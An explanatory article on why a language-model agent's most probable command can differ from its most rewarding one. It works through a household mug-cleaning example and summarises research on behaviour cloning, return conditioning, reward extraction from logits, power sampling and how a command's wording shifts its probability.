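# Action likelihood and action value in language model agents

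## Action likelihood and action value defined

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a passage. It can write text by choosing one token after another. Developers also use language models as agents that act in an environment, such as a game, a website or a simulated house. The agent program gives the model a task and a description of the current situation, and the model writes a short command such as "open drawer". The environment carries out the command and returns a new description, and the loop repeats until the task is over.

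The *action likelihood* of a command is the probability that the model assigns to its text, given the prompt and the history so far. The *action value* is the total reward that the agent will collect, on average, once it has given the command. The model learns its likelihoods from text, whereas action values depend on the environment and on what the agent does later. The two can therefore rank the same actions differently, and an agent that chooses actions by likelihood may fail at a task it could have completed. Researchers have measured this disagreement and tried to correct it with a separate estimate of value, a search over sequences of actions, or further training of the model. Most of their experiments use small open-weight models in simulated environments, so they provide much less evidence about the largest commercial systems.

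### A household task as a decision problem

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to act from rewards. For example, an agent in a simulated house might be told to put a clean mug on the desk. It is standing at the kitchen sink, holding a dirty mug. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where the agent is, what it is holding, and that the mug is dirty. The *actions* are the commands available to it, here "go to desk", "clean mug" and "open drawer". After each action, the environment gives a *reward*, a single number, which in this task is 1 when a clean mug arrives on the desk and 0 at every other step. The *return* is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the task, so here it is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

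The designer of the task has to choose the reward carefully. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces and may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. A bonus for washing the mug would carry a similar risk.

A language model receives the state as text. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a study of three open models acting in a small maze and a mock web shop, treats the current observation and the interaction history together as the state. The history matters because if the word "dirty" appeared only in an earlier observation and is no longer in the prompt, the model cannot tell this state from one in which the mug is clean.

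A *policy* is a rule that gives each available action a probability in a given state. A language model becomes a policy when someone runs its output as commands. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) calls this direct policy modelling. The *prior policy* is the unmodified model, used as a source of candidate actions and their probabilities.

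With a policy π fixed, the remaining definitions follow. Write G for the return, r₁ for the next reward, and so on up to the last reward rₙ:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Many authors multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so that early success counts for more than late success. With γ = 1 the two formulas agree. The action value, the state value and the advantage are then

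Q^π(s, a) = the average of G after taking action a in state s and following π from then on

V^π(s) = the average of G when following π from state s = Σₐ π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

The *state value* V is the average of the action values, each weighted by the probability of its action. The *advantage* A measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the advantages, weighted by the policy's probabilities, sum to zero, which is a useful check. A model that estimates V or Q is called a *value function* or *critic*.

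For the agent at the sink, suppose the figures are these.

| Action | Likelihood | Action value Q^π | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| go to desk | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.205 |
| clean mug | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.495 |
| open drawer | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.255 |

Because the return is either 1 or 0, each action value is a probability of success. Walking to the desk succeeds one time in ten, because the model nearly always puts the dirty mug down once it gets there. An agent that takes the most likely action therefore succeeds 10% of the time. One that samples from the model's probabilities succeeds 30.5% of the time (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.305), which is the state value. One that takes the action with the highest value succeeds 80% of the time. The three agents differ only in how they choose this one action, and the model samples every later action as usual.

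### How a language model assigns a probability to an action

The model does not produce the 0.30 for "clean mug" in one piece. It predicts one token at a time, and the likelihood of a command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets out for models that choose among written options. For a command with tokens w₁ to wₘ,

p(a | s) = p(w₁ | s) × p(w₂ | s, w₁) × … × p(wₘ | s, w₁, …, wₘ₋₁)

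The last token has to be the marker that ends the command, since otherwise the product would also include the probability of every longer command that starts the same way. If the model gives "clean" a probability of 0.40 as the first token, "mug" 0.75 after "clean", and the end marker 0.80 after "clean mug", the probability of the command "clean mug" is 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.24.

These products need not add up to one over the available actions, because the model also gives some probability to other text, such as a comment, a misspelt command, or a command that names an object not in the room. If the three products are 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, they total 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 is the probability of other text. Dividing each product by 0.80 gives the 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 in the table.

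Several strings can mean the same action. An environment may accept both "clean the mug" and "clean mug", so wording and length can change a likelihood without changing the action's effect. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) separates the probability of an action from the probability of each string that the software decodes as that action. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2024) let the model write freely, map each output to an executable command by a simple rule, and define the action's probability as the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that map to it.

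Some papers use "action" for a smaller unit. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) models the writing of a single response as a decision process in which every token is an action, the state is the text so far, and the only reward comes at the end. That suits training a model on whole answers. For an agent in a house, the natural unit is the command, because the environment does not change until the command is complete. The choice of unit also changes the number of possible actions. Yan and colleagues contrast tens of thousands of possible tokens with fewer than a hundred possible commands in the tasks they study.

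### Disagreement in ranking and regret

Likelihood and value disagree *in ranking* when one of two actions has the higher likelihood and the other the higher value. In the mug example, "go to desk" and "clean mug" are such a pair. The other two pairs have the same order by likelihood as by value.

*Regret* puts a price on the choice. It is the expected return lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one:

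regret(s, a) = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a), with the maximum over all available actions a′

"Go to desk" has a regret of 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. Sampling from the model has an average regret of 0.80 − 0.305 = 0.495. (The term often denotes a running total over many decisions, as in Murphy's plots of cumulative regret; the figure for one decision is a single term of that sum.)

A ranking error can do much less harm than this. Suppose the model reliably noticed its mistake at the desk and walked back to the sink, so that "go to desk" led to success 78% of the time. "Go to desk" would still wrongly be the likeliest action, but an agent that took it would succeed only 2 percentage points less often than one that took the best action. An error lower in the ranking may do no harm. Suppose "clean mug" has likelihood 0.60, "open drawer" 0.30 and "go to desk" 0.10, with the values in the table. The last two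 are in the wrong order, but an agent that takes the likeliest action still cleans the mug. An agent that samples its actions succeeds 50.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% if the likelihoods of the last two were swapped.

That last figure also shows that a correct ranking does not remove regret. At 51.5%, the likelihoods rank all three actions correctly, but the sampling agent still falls 28.5 points short of the best choice because it chooses poor actions 40% of the time. The number of ranking errors is therefore a weak guide to how much an agent loses, and a study that reports only that number does not establish how large the problem is.

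### Value under the model's own play and under perfect play

The action values in the table assume that the model itself chooses every later action. The *optimal action value*, written Q*, instead assumes the best possible later actions. If a flawless planner took over after the first step and had unlimited time, it would succeed after any of the three actions. From the desk, it would walk back to the sink, wash the mug and return. From the open drawer, it would turn to the sink at once. Q* is therefore 1 for all three actions, and the regret of "go to desk" falls from 0.70 to zero.

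The two quantities obey almost the same equation. With s′ for the next state, r(s, a) for the immediate reward, and an average over possible next states,

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average of Σ π(a′ | s′) Q^π(s′, a′)

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average of max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum in the upper line weights each possible next action by how often the policy takes it, including actions that are mistakes. The maximum in the lower line applies when the agent always takes the best next action.

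Ties like the one in the mug example are common when γ = 1. Murphy illustrates them with a corridor that has a reward at one end. From the middle cell, a step away from the goal has the same Q* as a step towards it, since a perfect agent can always turn back. A discount breaks the tie. With γ = 0.9 in the mug task, "clean mug" leads to the reward on the third action (wash, walk, put down), so its Q* is 0.9² = 0.81. "Open drawer" wastes one step, which lowers Q* to 0.729, and "go to desk" wastes two, which lowers it to about 0.656. Q* therefore ranks "open drawer" above "go to desk", while Q^π ranks them the other way round. A tight step limit also breaks the tie, because only "clean mug" can succeed with three steps left.

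The right quantity depends on how later actions will be chosen. If the agent keeps sampling from the language model, Q^π gives its expected return, and "go to desk" is a bad move. If the agent instead takes the action with the highest Q^π in every state, its later behaviour improves too, and the old values understate what it can now achieve. Murphy gives the standard guarantee, known as the policy improvement theorem. If the values are exact, the new policy does at least as well as the old one from every state, and in a finite problem, repeated rounds of evaluation and improvement end at an optimal policy.

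Published experiments differ in which action value they estimate, sometimes within a single paper. In the web shop, Luo and colleagues let the model continue from a candidate click 40 times and average the final scores, which estimates Q^π. A "worse" click is therefore one after which this particular model tends to make a poorer purchase. In the maze, they score a move by the length of the shortest path from the cell it leads to, using the map revealed so far and counting unseen cells as free. A worse move there is one that lengthens the known route. This score resembles Q* because it assumes perfect later moves, although the map may be wrong.

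### Calibrated text prediction and expected return

Even a very good predictor of text need not close the gap between an action's likelihood and its value. A forecast is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a probability of 0.60 happen 60% of the time. If 600 of a thousand transcripts that match the agent's situation, as far as the text shows, continue with "go to desk", then a likelihood of 0.60 is exactly right as a prediction of text. It measures how often writers put that command next, regardless of whether those 600 episodes succeeded.

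Changing the reward can change an action's value without changing its likelihood. Suppose the task designer stops checking whether the mug is clean but leaves the prompt as it was. The value of "go to desk" rises to nearly 1, while its likelihood stays at 0.60 because the model receives the same text. Likelihoods must also sum to one across the possible actions, so a new plausible command lowers the likelihood of at least one other. Action values have no fixed total, so the commands in a state may all have high values or all have low ones.

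An action's likelihood can still be a useful guide to its value. If the training text recorded an expert at the task, the common action would usually be the good one. *How Can LLM Guide RL?* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reinforcement learner can learn from much less data when the model's policy is close to the optimal one. The paper also gives a reason not to count on this closeness, which is that the model learned from a fixed body of text, without feedback from the environment in which it must now act. How much common actions differ from rewarding ones depends on what that text contains.

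A model is also called calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% probability are correct 80% of the time. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* observes that neither next-token training nor later training on human preferences requires such a match. For an agent with a 0-or-1 reward, a calibrated forecast of success after each action would be Q^π. The likelihood of the action's text is instead the probability that this text comes next.

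### The test environments

The experiments on this subject return again and again to a handful of simulated environments.

**ALFWorld** (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a set of text-based household tasks built to match a visual simulator of the same rooms. The mug example is modeled on one of its six task types, cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. The usual test set has 134 tasks in rooms that do not appear in training. The agent gives commands such as "go to", "take", "open" and "clean", with up to 50 available at once.

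*WebShop* (2022) describes a simulated shopping site where an agent reads a written request, searches, clicks through pages and buys a product. The reward runs from 0 to 1 depending on how well the purchase fits the request, so an action value here is an expected score rather than a chance of success.

**ScienceWorld** (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is a text world for elementary-school science experiments. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) counts 30 task types across ten topics, with tasks such as melting ice, growing a plant and wiring a simple circuit.

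**TextCraft** is a text game similar to Minecraft. The agent gathers ingredients and follows recipes to turn them into a target item, often making several intermediate products first.

**Text Overcooked** is a text-based cooking game in which the agent has at most eight actions to choose from at a time. In the version Yan and colleagues use, the agent must deliver either a dish of chopped tomato or a tomato and lettuce salad, and it earns smaller rewards for progress.

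**Grid worlds** are small boards on which the agent moves up, down, left or right towards a goal. In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes. In Luo and colleagues' five-by-five maze, the agent sees only the four neighbouring cells and has 24 steps to reach the goal.

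## Why an action common in the training text may have a low payoff

Developers first train a language model to predict text that other people wrote. They adjust its parameters until the next tokens in that text are as probable as possible, a procedure known as maximum likelihood estimation. For a single situation s, the outcome is easy to work out. If the writers took action a on n(a) occasions out of N, training maximises

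Σₐ n(a) log p(a | s), subject to Σₐ p(a | s) = 1

and the maximum lies at p(a | s) = n(a)/N, the share of writers who took the action. No reward appears in the calculation.

Most situations in which a real model has to act are new to it, so it generalises from similar ones, but it still estimates the same quantity. This is *behaviour cloning*, the reinforcement learning term for copying what a demonstrator did in each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes both pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) as behaviour cloning. The model copies a written record, which may differ from what people did. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) points out that a web page often gives a mathematics problem and its answer but omits the derivation. A story about a kitchen is just as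 likely to leave out someone checking whether the mug was dirty, however useful the check was.

### The expert case

For one kind of writer, frequency and value rank actions identically. Suppose that all the text comes from an expert who chooses each action with probability

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α)

where α is a temperature. With a small α the expert nearly always takes the best action, and with a large α the choices are almost even. This policy maximises the average action value plus α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. For a single state, the problem is to

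maximise Σₐ p(a) Q(a) − α Σₐ p(a) log p(a), subject to Σₐ p(a) = 1

Setting the derivative for each p(a) to zero gives Q(a) − α log p(a) = c, with the same constant c for every action. So p(a) = exp((Q(a) − c)/α), and because the probabilities sum to one, c = α log Σₐ exp(Q(a)/α). This constant is the V in the expert's formula. Taking logarithms gives

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α

An action's log-probability is its advantage divided by α. The advantage is measured here against a "soft" state value V, which is the average action value plus the entropy bonus. V differs from the ordinary state value by the same amount for every action in the state, so the difference cannot affect the ranking. In a task with several steps, Q also includes the entropy bonuses of later steps. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for that case.

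Suppose an expert at the sink has action values of 0.81 for "clean mug", 0.73 for "open drawer" and 0.66 for "go to desk", with α = 0.05. The formula gives these actions probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. Anyone who knew α could recover the differences in value from the text alone. For example, 0.05 × log(0.80/0.16) = 0.08, which is the difference between 0.81 and 0.73. An agent that copied this expert perfectly could always take the most likely command and would not need a critic.

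The result depends on several conditions, none of which ordinary text meets. All the writers must have the same goal and the same skill, the model must have the information they had, and the history in its prompt must be one that they produced.

### Writers with different goals

Suppose that two-thirds of the writers whose text matches the scene at the sink want a mug on the desk and don't care whether it is clean. The other third want a clean mug there and choose as the expert above does. Suppose also that all of these writers are good at what they are trying to do.

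| Writers | Share | go to desk | clean mug | open drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| want any mug on the desk | 2/3 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| want a clean mug on the desk | 1/3 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| all writers | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The bottom row shows the likelihoods from the original mug example. A mixture of competent people is enough to produce them, and the most likely command is the worst of the three for anyone who wants a clean mug.

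A prompt that states the goal narrows the mixture of matching transcripts. If the words "put a clean mug on the desk" appear ten times as often before the second group's transcripts as before the first group's, then five-sixths of the transcripts that match the longer prompt belong to the second group. The likelihoods become 0.675 for "clean mug", 0.18 for "go to desk" and 0.145 for "open drawer". The best action is now the most likely, but the other two are still in the wrong order. How much an instruction helps depends on how strongly the training text links it to different behaviour, and that link may be weak for an unusual task in an unusual environment.

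### Writers of uneven skill

Differences in skill among writers need not change the ranking of actions if the weaker writers are only more erratic. Suppose half the writers act like the expert and the other half have the same action values but α = 1, so they choose almost at random (0.36, 0.33 and 0.31). The combined likelihoods are 0.58 for "clean mug", 0.25 for "open drawer" and 0.17 for "go to desk". The order is unchanged because both groups rank the actions the same way. But an agent that samples from these likelihoods chooses "clean mug" 58% of the time instead of 80%.

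A mistake does more harm when it is shared. If the weaker half forget that the mug is dirty and walk straight to the desk 90% of the time, "go to desk" gets a likelihood of 0.47 and "clean mug" gets at most 0.45, so the mistake is more likely than the correct action.

*Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) concludes that a behaviour clone can be only as good as the policy that generated its data, which is not good enough when the data do not come from selected experts. This is true of a clone that samples its actions. A clone that always takes the most common action can beat the average writer when writers make different mistakes, as it does in the erratic case, but it will still repeat a mistake that most writers make.

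### Facts that the writer knew

People often act on knowledge that the text describing their actions doesn't record. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize (reward +1) and the other a frog (reward −1). An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. A model trained on these recordings will correctly give each box a likelihood of one half. An agent that chooses according to those likelihoods earns 0 on average, while the expert earns 1.

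Suppose the example has a third action, peeking under a lid, which reduces the payoff by 0.1. The expert never needs to peek, so peeking has a likelihood of zero. But an agent that does not know where the prize is earns 0.9 by peeking and then opening the right box, far more than it would earn from either action in the recordings. Actions that gather information will tend to be rarer in text by informed writers than their value to an uninformed agent would justify. For example, someone describing their own kitchen goes straight to the right cupboard, so an agent that imitates them goes straight to a cupboard without knowing whether it is the right one.

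### The agent's own actions as false evidence

Missing knowledge also distorts what the model predicts after it has acted. In the recordings, whoever opened box 1 found the prize there. So after the agent opens box 1, a model that treats this choice like any other text predicts with certainty that the prize is there. The true chance is still one half, because the agent picked the box blindly. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

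Ortega and colleagues' second example shows the error building up over time. A slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each other arm 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. The failure should divide the odds that arm 3, rather than any given other arm, is the best by three (0.25/0.75). But if the imitator treats its own pull as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six (0.60/0.10), so each failed pull doubles them. The paper prints three runs of twenty pulls for this imitator. One run settled on the best arm. Another moved to a wrong arm almost at once and stayed there while it paid out only five times in twenty, and the third also ended mostly on a wrong arm. When Ortega and colleagues removed the imitator's own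 pulls from the evidence and kept the payouts, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm.

The hidden fact can be the writer's competence. Suppose half the writers make a mistake on 4% of their steps and the other half on 40%. At the start, the model predicts a mistake with probability 0.22. If the agent then makes one, the odds that the transcript comes from a careless writer rise to ten to one, and the predicted chance of another mistake rises to 0.37, even though the task has not changed. The same mechanism would favour any action that is already frequent in the prompt.

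The correct calculation treats the agent's actions as *interventions*, which have effects but reveal nothing about facts the agent did not know when it chose them. To train a model to do this, Ortega and colleagues let it act and have an expert name the action they would have taken at each step. Recorded transcripts cannot supply those answers once the agent departs from the recording, and they leave that case as an open problem. They also say that the error is small when the observations reveal the hidden fact, because the model then has little left to infer from its own behaviour. The error should therefore be smaller in a game that prints "the mug is dirty" after every command than in one that mentions it once. These results are calculations on constructed examples, so they establish that the mechanism exists but do not measure its size in any language model.

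### Asking for a high return

If the problem is that the text mixes good behaviour with bad, an obvious fix is to label each recorded episode with its return and then ask the model for actions that go with a high return. The Decision Transformer, a sequence model for control tasks, learns to predict the next action from the history and the return that followed. When using the model, the operator enters the desired return. A prompt such as "an expert completed this task successfully" is an informal version of the same idea.

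By Bayes' rule, the model's prediction is

P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

A model asked for a return R chooses an action with a probability proportional to the action's frequency in the training data times the chance of obtaining R after it. That chance differs from the action's average return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a gambling game in which the recorded players chose three actions equally often. A safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses so heavily otherwise that it averages −2.5. The other gamble never pays exactly 1. In two-thirds of the episodes with a return of 1, the player took the safe action, and in the other third the player won the first gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time, and its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) =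 −0.17. More data cannot help, because selecting episodes with a return of 1 excludes every episode in which the gamble lost.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained this way reliably reaches the requested outcome exactly when knowing the outcome would not help predict how the environment responds to the actions. A deterministic environment meets this condition, since an action sequence that worked once will work again. Their method, ESPER, sorts episodes into clusters so that knowing an episode's cluster gives no information about the environment's random events. It then labels each episode with the average return of its cluster and trains the policy on those labels. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, with a reward of 1 for making a tile of 128, ESPER scored 0.81, compared with 0.57 for conditioning on raw returns and 0.70 for a standard method that learns action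 values. Conditioning on raw returns did no better with all five million recorded frames than with 5% of them. The experiments used models trained on the games themselves, not language models. ESPER works by replacing what happened in an episode with an estimate of what happens on average, so it reintroduces a form of action value.

Household text games have little randomness of their own, but Paster and colleagues note that hidden information has the same effect as chance. A writer who found the mug in the first drawer they opened was lucky. Many transcripts of quick successes come from such writers, and a model that imitates them will open one drawer with no plan for the others. Ortega and colleagues observe that requesting a desired outcome is a choice by the agent, just as its actions are, and a model that treats the request as an observed fact will draw false conclusions about the task.

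### Reward functions read out of a language model

Several researchers have taken the expert formula in the opposite direction. If log-probability is a scaled advantage, a trained language model already contains a value function, and the only problem is to extract it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, start from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. They show that one standard objective for this search, inverse soft Q-learning, has the same form as next-token training. The model's logits (the raw scores that it converts into probabilities) therefore solve it, and can serve as action values for tokens. The reward for a token follows by subtraction:

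r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Over a whole response, all the V terms cancel except the first, so the reward of a response is α times its log-probability, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

On RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, the reward extracted from the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time. The best of four reward models that developers had trained on preference data scored 70.1%. Reinforcement learning on the extracted reward raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. Li and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a model trained to imitate an expert falls short of that expert. With imitation alone, the bound grows with the square of the response's length because errors compound. After reinforcement learning on the extracted reward, it grows only in proportion to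 the length. Li and colleagues describe their experiments as initial. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also been trained to follow instructions, so the 70.2% can't be attributed to next-token prediction alone.

The theorems assume that the text comes from an expert of the kind described above, who is optimal for one true reward apart from the entropy term. Without that assumption, the extraction still returns a reward, but it may not be one that anyone was pursuing. Applied to the mixture at the sink, the extraction gives "go to desk" a value α log 2 higher than "clean mug". Action values defined as logits rank the actions in a state exactly as the likelihoods do, so they cannot correct an error in that ranking. Rafailov and colleagues point out that any language model is optimal for *some* reward, which is true of a bad agent as well as a good one.

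Rafailov and colleagues' result applies to models that have been given information about what is good. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. Rafailov and colleagues show that the log-ratio between the trained model's probability for a token and the original model's, times a constant, acts as an advantage for the reward implied by the preferences. When they put a wrong salary and job title in a summary of a job offer, the token scores identified both errors, although the training labels had covered only whole summaries. Searching for summaries that the trained model finds more likely should therefore produce better ones. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, keeping the five most likely partial summaries at each step raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the output to a reference summary by 10 to 15%. Keeping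 more than five made the summaries very long and lowered the win rate, which they interpret as over-optimisation of an imperfect reward.

Neither paper tests an agent in an environment, and the mathematics changes there. Both treat each token as an action whose only effect is to lengthen the text, so the next state is certain. When an environment answers, the next state is partly random, and the value terms no longer cancel over an episode. What remains, added up over the steps, is

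V(s′) − average of V(s′)

This is the amount by which the environment's responses turned out better or worse than expected, which is luck and is not contained in the probabilities of the agent's actions. Even for plain text, next-token training also does not determine how good one state is compared with another, because adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) recasts inverse soft Q-learning as maximum likelihood plus a temporal-difference term, which ties the value at each step to the value at the next. Rafailov and colleagues name agents as future work and think that preference training on full trajectories could teach them to explore well. The new information would again come from the preferences, much as it comes from the environment in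 training on reward.

### Sampling that favours likelier text

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) provides the strongest practical evidence for trusting likelihood. Karan and Du left the model unchanged but sampled complete responses in proportion to their probability raised to the fourth power, which makes likely responses much more likely. The usual method, low-temperature sampling, sharpens the choice of each token separately. In an example adapted from theirs, a model gives the two-token texts "ab", "ba" and "bb" probabilities of 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28, and the power is two for simplicity. Token-by-token sharpening starts with "b" 62% of the time, because "b" is the more likely first token, but sharpening whole texts starts with "a" 55% of the time, because "ab" is the most likely text. Sharpening whole texts takes account of what each token leads to, as an action value does,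 but it uses the probability of what follows rather than the reward.

Computing these sharpened probabilities directly is infeasible because it requires a sum over all possible texts. Karan and Du approximate them by repeatedly choosing a random position, rewriting everything after it, and keeping the new version with a probability that depends on the two versions' likelihoods. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with low-temperature sampling and 74.8% with their method, which generated nearly nine times the usual number of tokens. The same model scored 78.5% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, their method raised the score of the small model Phi-3.5-mini-instruct from 21.3% to 73.2%. A later paper, *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026), runs several such samplers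 at different strengths and exchanges texts between them. Its method beat models trained with reinforcement learning and matched frontier models in some tests.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, states the assumption behind all this, that the continuations a model finds likelier also tend to be correct. This often holds for reasoning problems, probably because many writers were seeking the same answer, while wrong answers vary. But Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found limits even there. Sharpening the samples that go into a majority vote lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. Suppose that three derivations of the right answer have probability 0.2 each and a single derivation of a wrong answer has 0.3. The right answer leads by 0.6 to 0.3, but if sharpening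 raises each derivation's probability to the fourth power, the wrong answer leads by 0.0081 to 0.0048.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether the sharpened distribution is the right target. They prove that it is the optimum of reinforcement learning with log-likelihood as the reward and a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this log-likelihood a self-reward, and it matches the reward that Li and colleagues extract, apart from scale and a constant. Talwar and colleagues then trained small models directly towards the target. One improved on both benchmarks, a weaker one gained less than it did from a cruder sampler, and a third collapsed into very short answers, which have high probability because they contain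 few tokens. They recovered most of the benefit on mathematics just by generating 16 texts in parallel and repeatedly keeping the most likely.

Karan and Du tested only tasks that end with a single response, and their method may not carry over unchanged to interactive tasks. Their sampler improves a text by going back and rewriting it, but an agent cannot undo a command that the environment has executed unless the environment allows a restart from an earlier state. If the model instead predicts the environment's responses and the sampler sharpens the whole predicted episode, it will inflate the probability of the most likely responses as well as the most likely actions. For example, raising the probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing them shrinks a 10% risk of disaster to about 0.015%.

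The correlation between likelihood and success also has to hold in the new setting. At the sink, raising the mixed writers' likelihoods for this one command to the fourth power and rescaling them increases the likelihood of "go to desk" from 0.60 to 0.94. With the action values of the original example, the agent's chance of success falls from 30.5% to 14%. With the single expert's likelihoods, the same operation would make the agent clean the mug 99.8% of the time.

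## How wording and length change an action's probability

A language model assigns probabilities to strings, and several strings may stand for the same action. Suppose an agent is at the sink, and its model gives "go to desk" a probability of 0.25, "clean the mug" 0.18 and "wash the mug" 0.17. A program that runs the most likely string sends the agent to the desk. But the environment responds to "clean the mug" and "wash the mug" in the same way, so an agent that sampled its commands from the model would wash the mug 35% of the time and go to the desk 25% of the time. The error comes from comparing single strings, not from the goals or skill of the people who wrote the training text.

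### Several phrasings of one action

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect and studied it in multiple-choice tests. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the option reads "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability, because most of the probability of the right answer goes to more common names that are not among the options.

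Their correction divides a phrase's probability by its probability after a short generic prompt:

score(a) = p(a | specific prompt) / p(a | generic prompt)

The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information between the phrase and the situation, which measures how much the situation raises the phrase's probability. For an agent, the generic prompt might be "The next command is". If "go to desk" has a probability of 0.20 after that prompt, "clean the mug" 0.06 and "wash the mug" 0.05, the ratios are 1.25, 3.0 and 3.4, so both commands for cleaning the mug now score higher than "go to desk".

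Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 test sets with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. At every size, it scored best or tied for best on more than 60% of the test sets. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On ARC Easy, also a set of science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. The researchers suspect that the right answers there are often stock phrases, which the division penalises.

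Their evidence that competition between phrasings explains the gains is weaker. In COPA, a test about causes and effects, they reversed each question so that the model scored the same sentence after each option, which prevents phrasings from competing. If competition had been lowering plain probability's accuracy, the reversal should have raised it. Accuracy rose at four model sizes, stayed the same at one and fell at three, including the two largest. However, the reversed questions read less naturally, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

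Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that competition can change the choice only if the probability left for all other text is at least as large as the gap between the top two options. If those options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of that went to synonyms for the weaker option, its total would reach only 0.45. At the sink, competition can change the choice, because the gap between "go to desk" and "clean the mug" is 0.07 and "wash the mug" alone holds 0.17.

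Listing the options in the prompt reduces the leftover probability. When the prompt also included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers from the instruction-tuned models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested. Holtzman and colleagues' correction generally lowered accuracy for models that benefited from seeing the options. Listing the legal commands in an agent's prompt should therefore remove much of the problem in a modern model. However, listing options can also reduce accuracy, as it did substantially for two older models without instruction tuning.

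An action that is right in many situations has a high generic probability, so the division lowers its score even where it is the right choice. In a household game, this would lower the scores of "go to" commands most. When the environment accepts a short, known set of phrasings, adding up their probabilities avoids this problem. Wiegreffe and colleagues treat that sum as the ideal but point out that nobody can list every synonym for an ordinary answer.

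### Scoring a list of commands

Many agent programs restrict the model to a list of legal commands. They compute the probability of each command string and rescale these probabilities to sum to one. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) took this rule from SayCan, an earlier robot-planning system, and based their method, GLAM, on it. In a simulated room, their agent used Flan-T5, an open model with 780 million parameters, to choose from six commands, such as "turn left", "go forward" and "pick up". The prompt listed the commands, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model's probabilities.

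The agent succeeded in 80% of episodes after 250,000 training steps. A small conventional reinforcement learner and a copy of Flan-T5 without its language training still succeeded in less than 20% after 1.5 million steps. Scoring a list rules out illegal commands and keeps what the model learned from text, but the model must process every command on the list at every step.

The trained probabilities still depended on the wording. When Carta and colleagues replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", the agent's success rate fell to 12%, 87% below its level with the original words. The values of the actions had not changed, since the agent could still reach the same places by the same moves.

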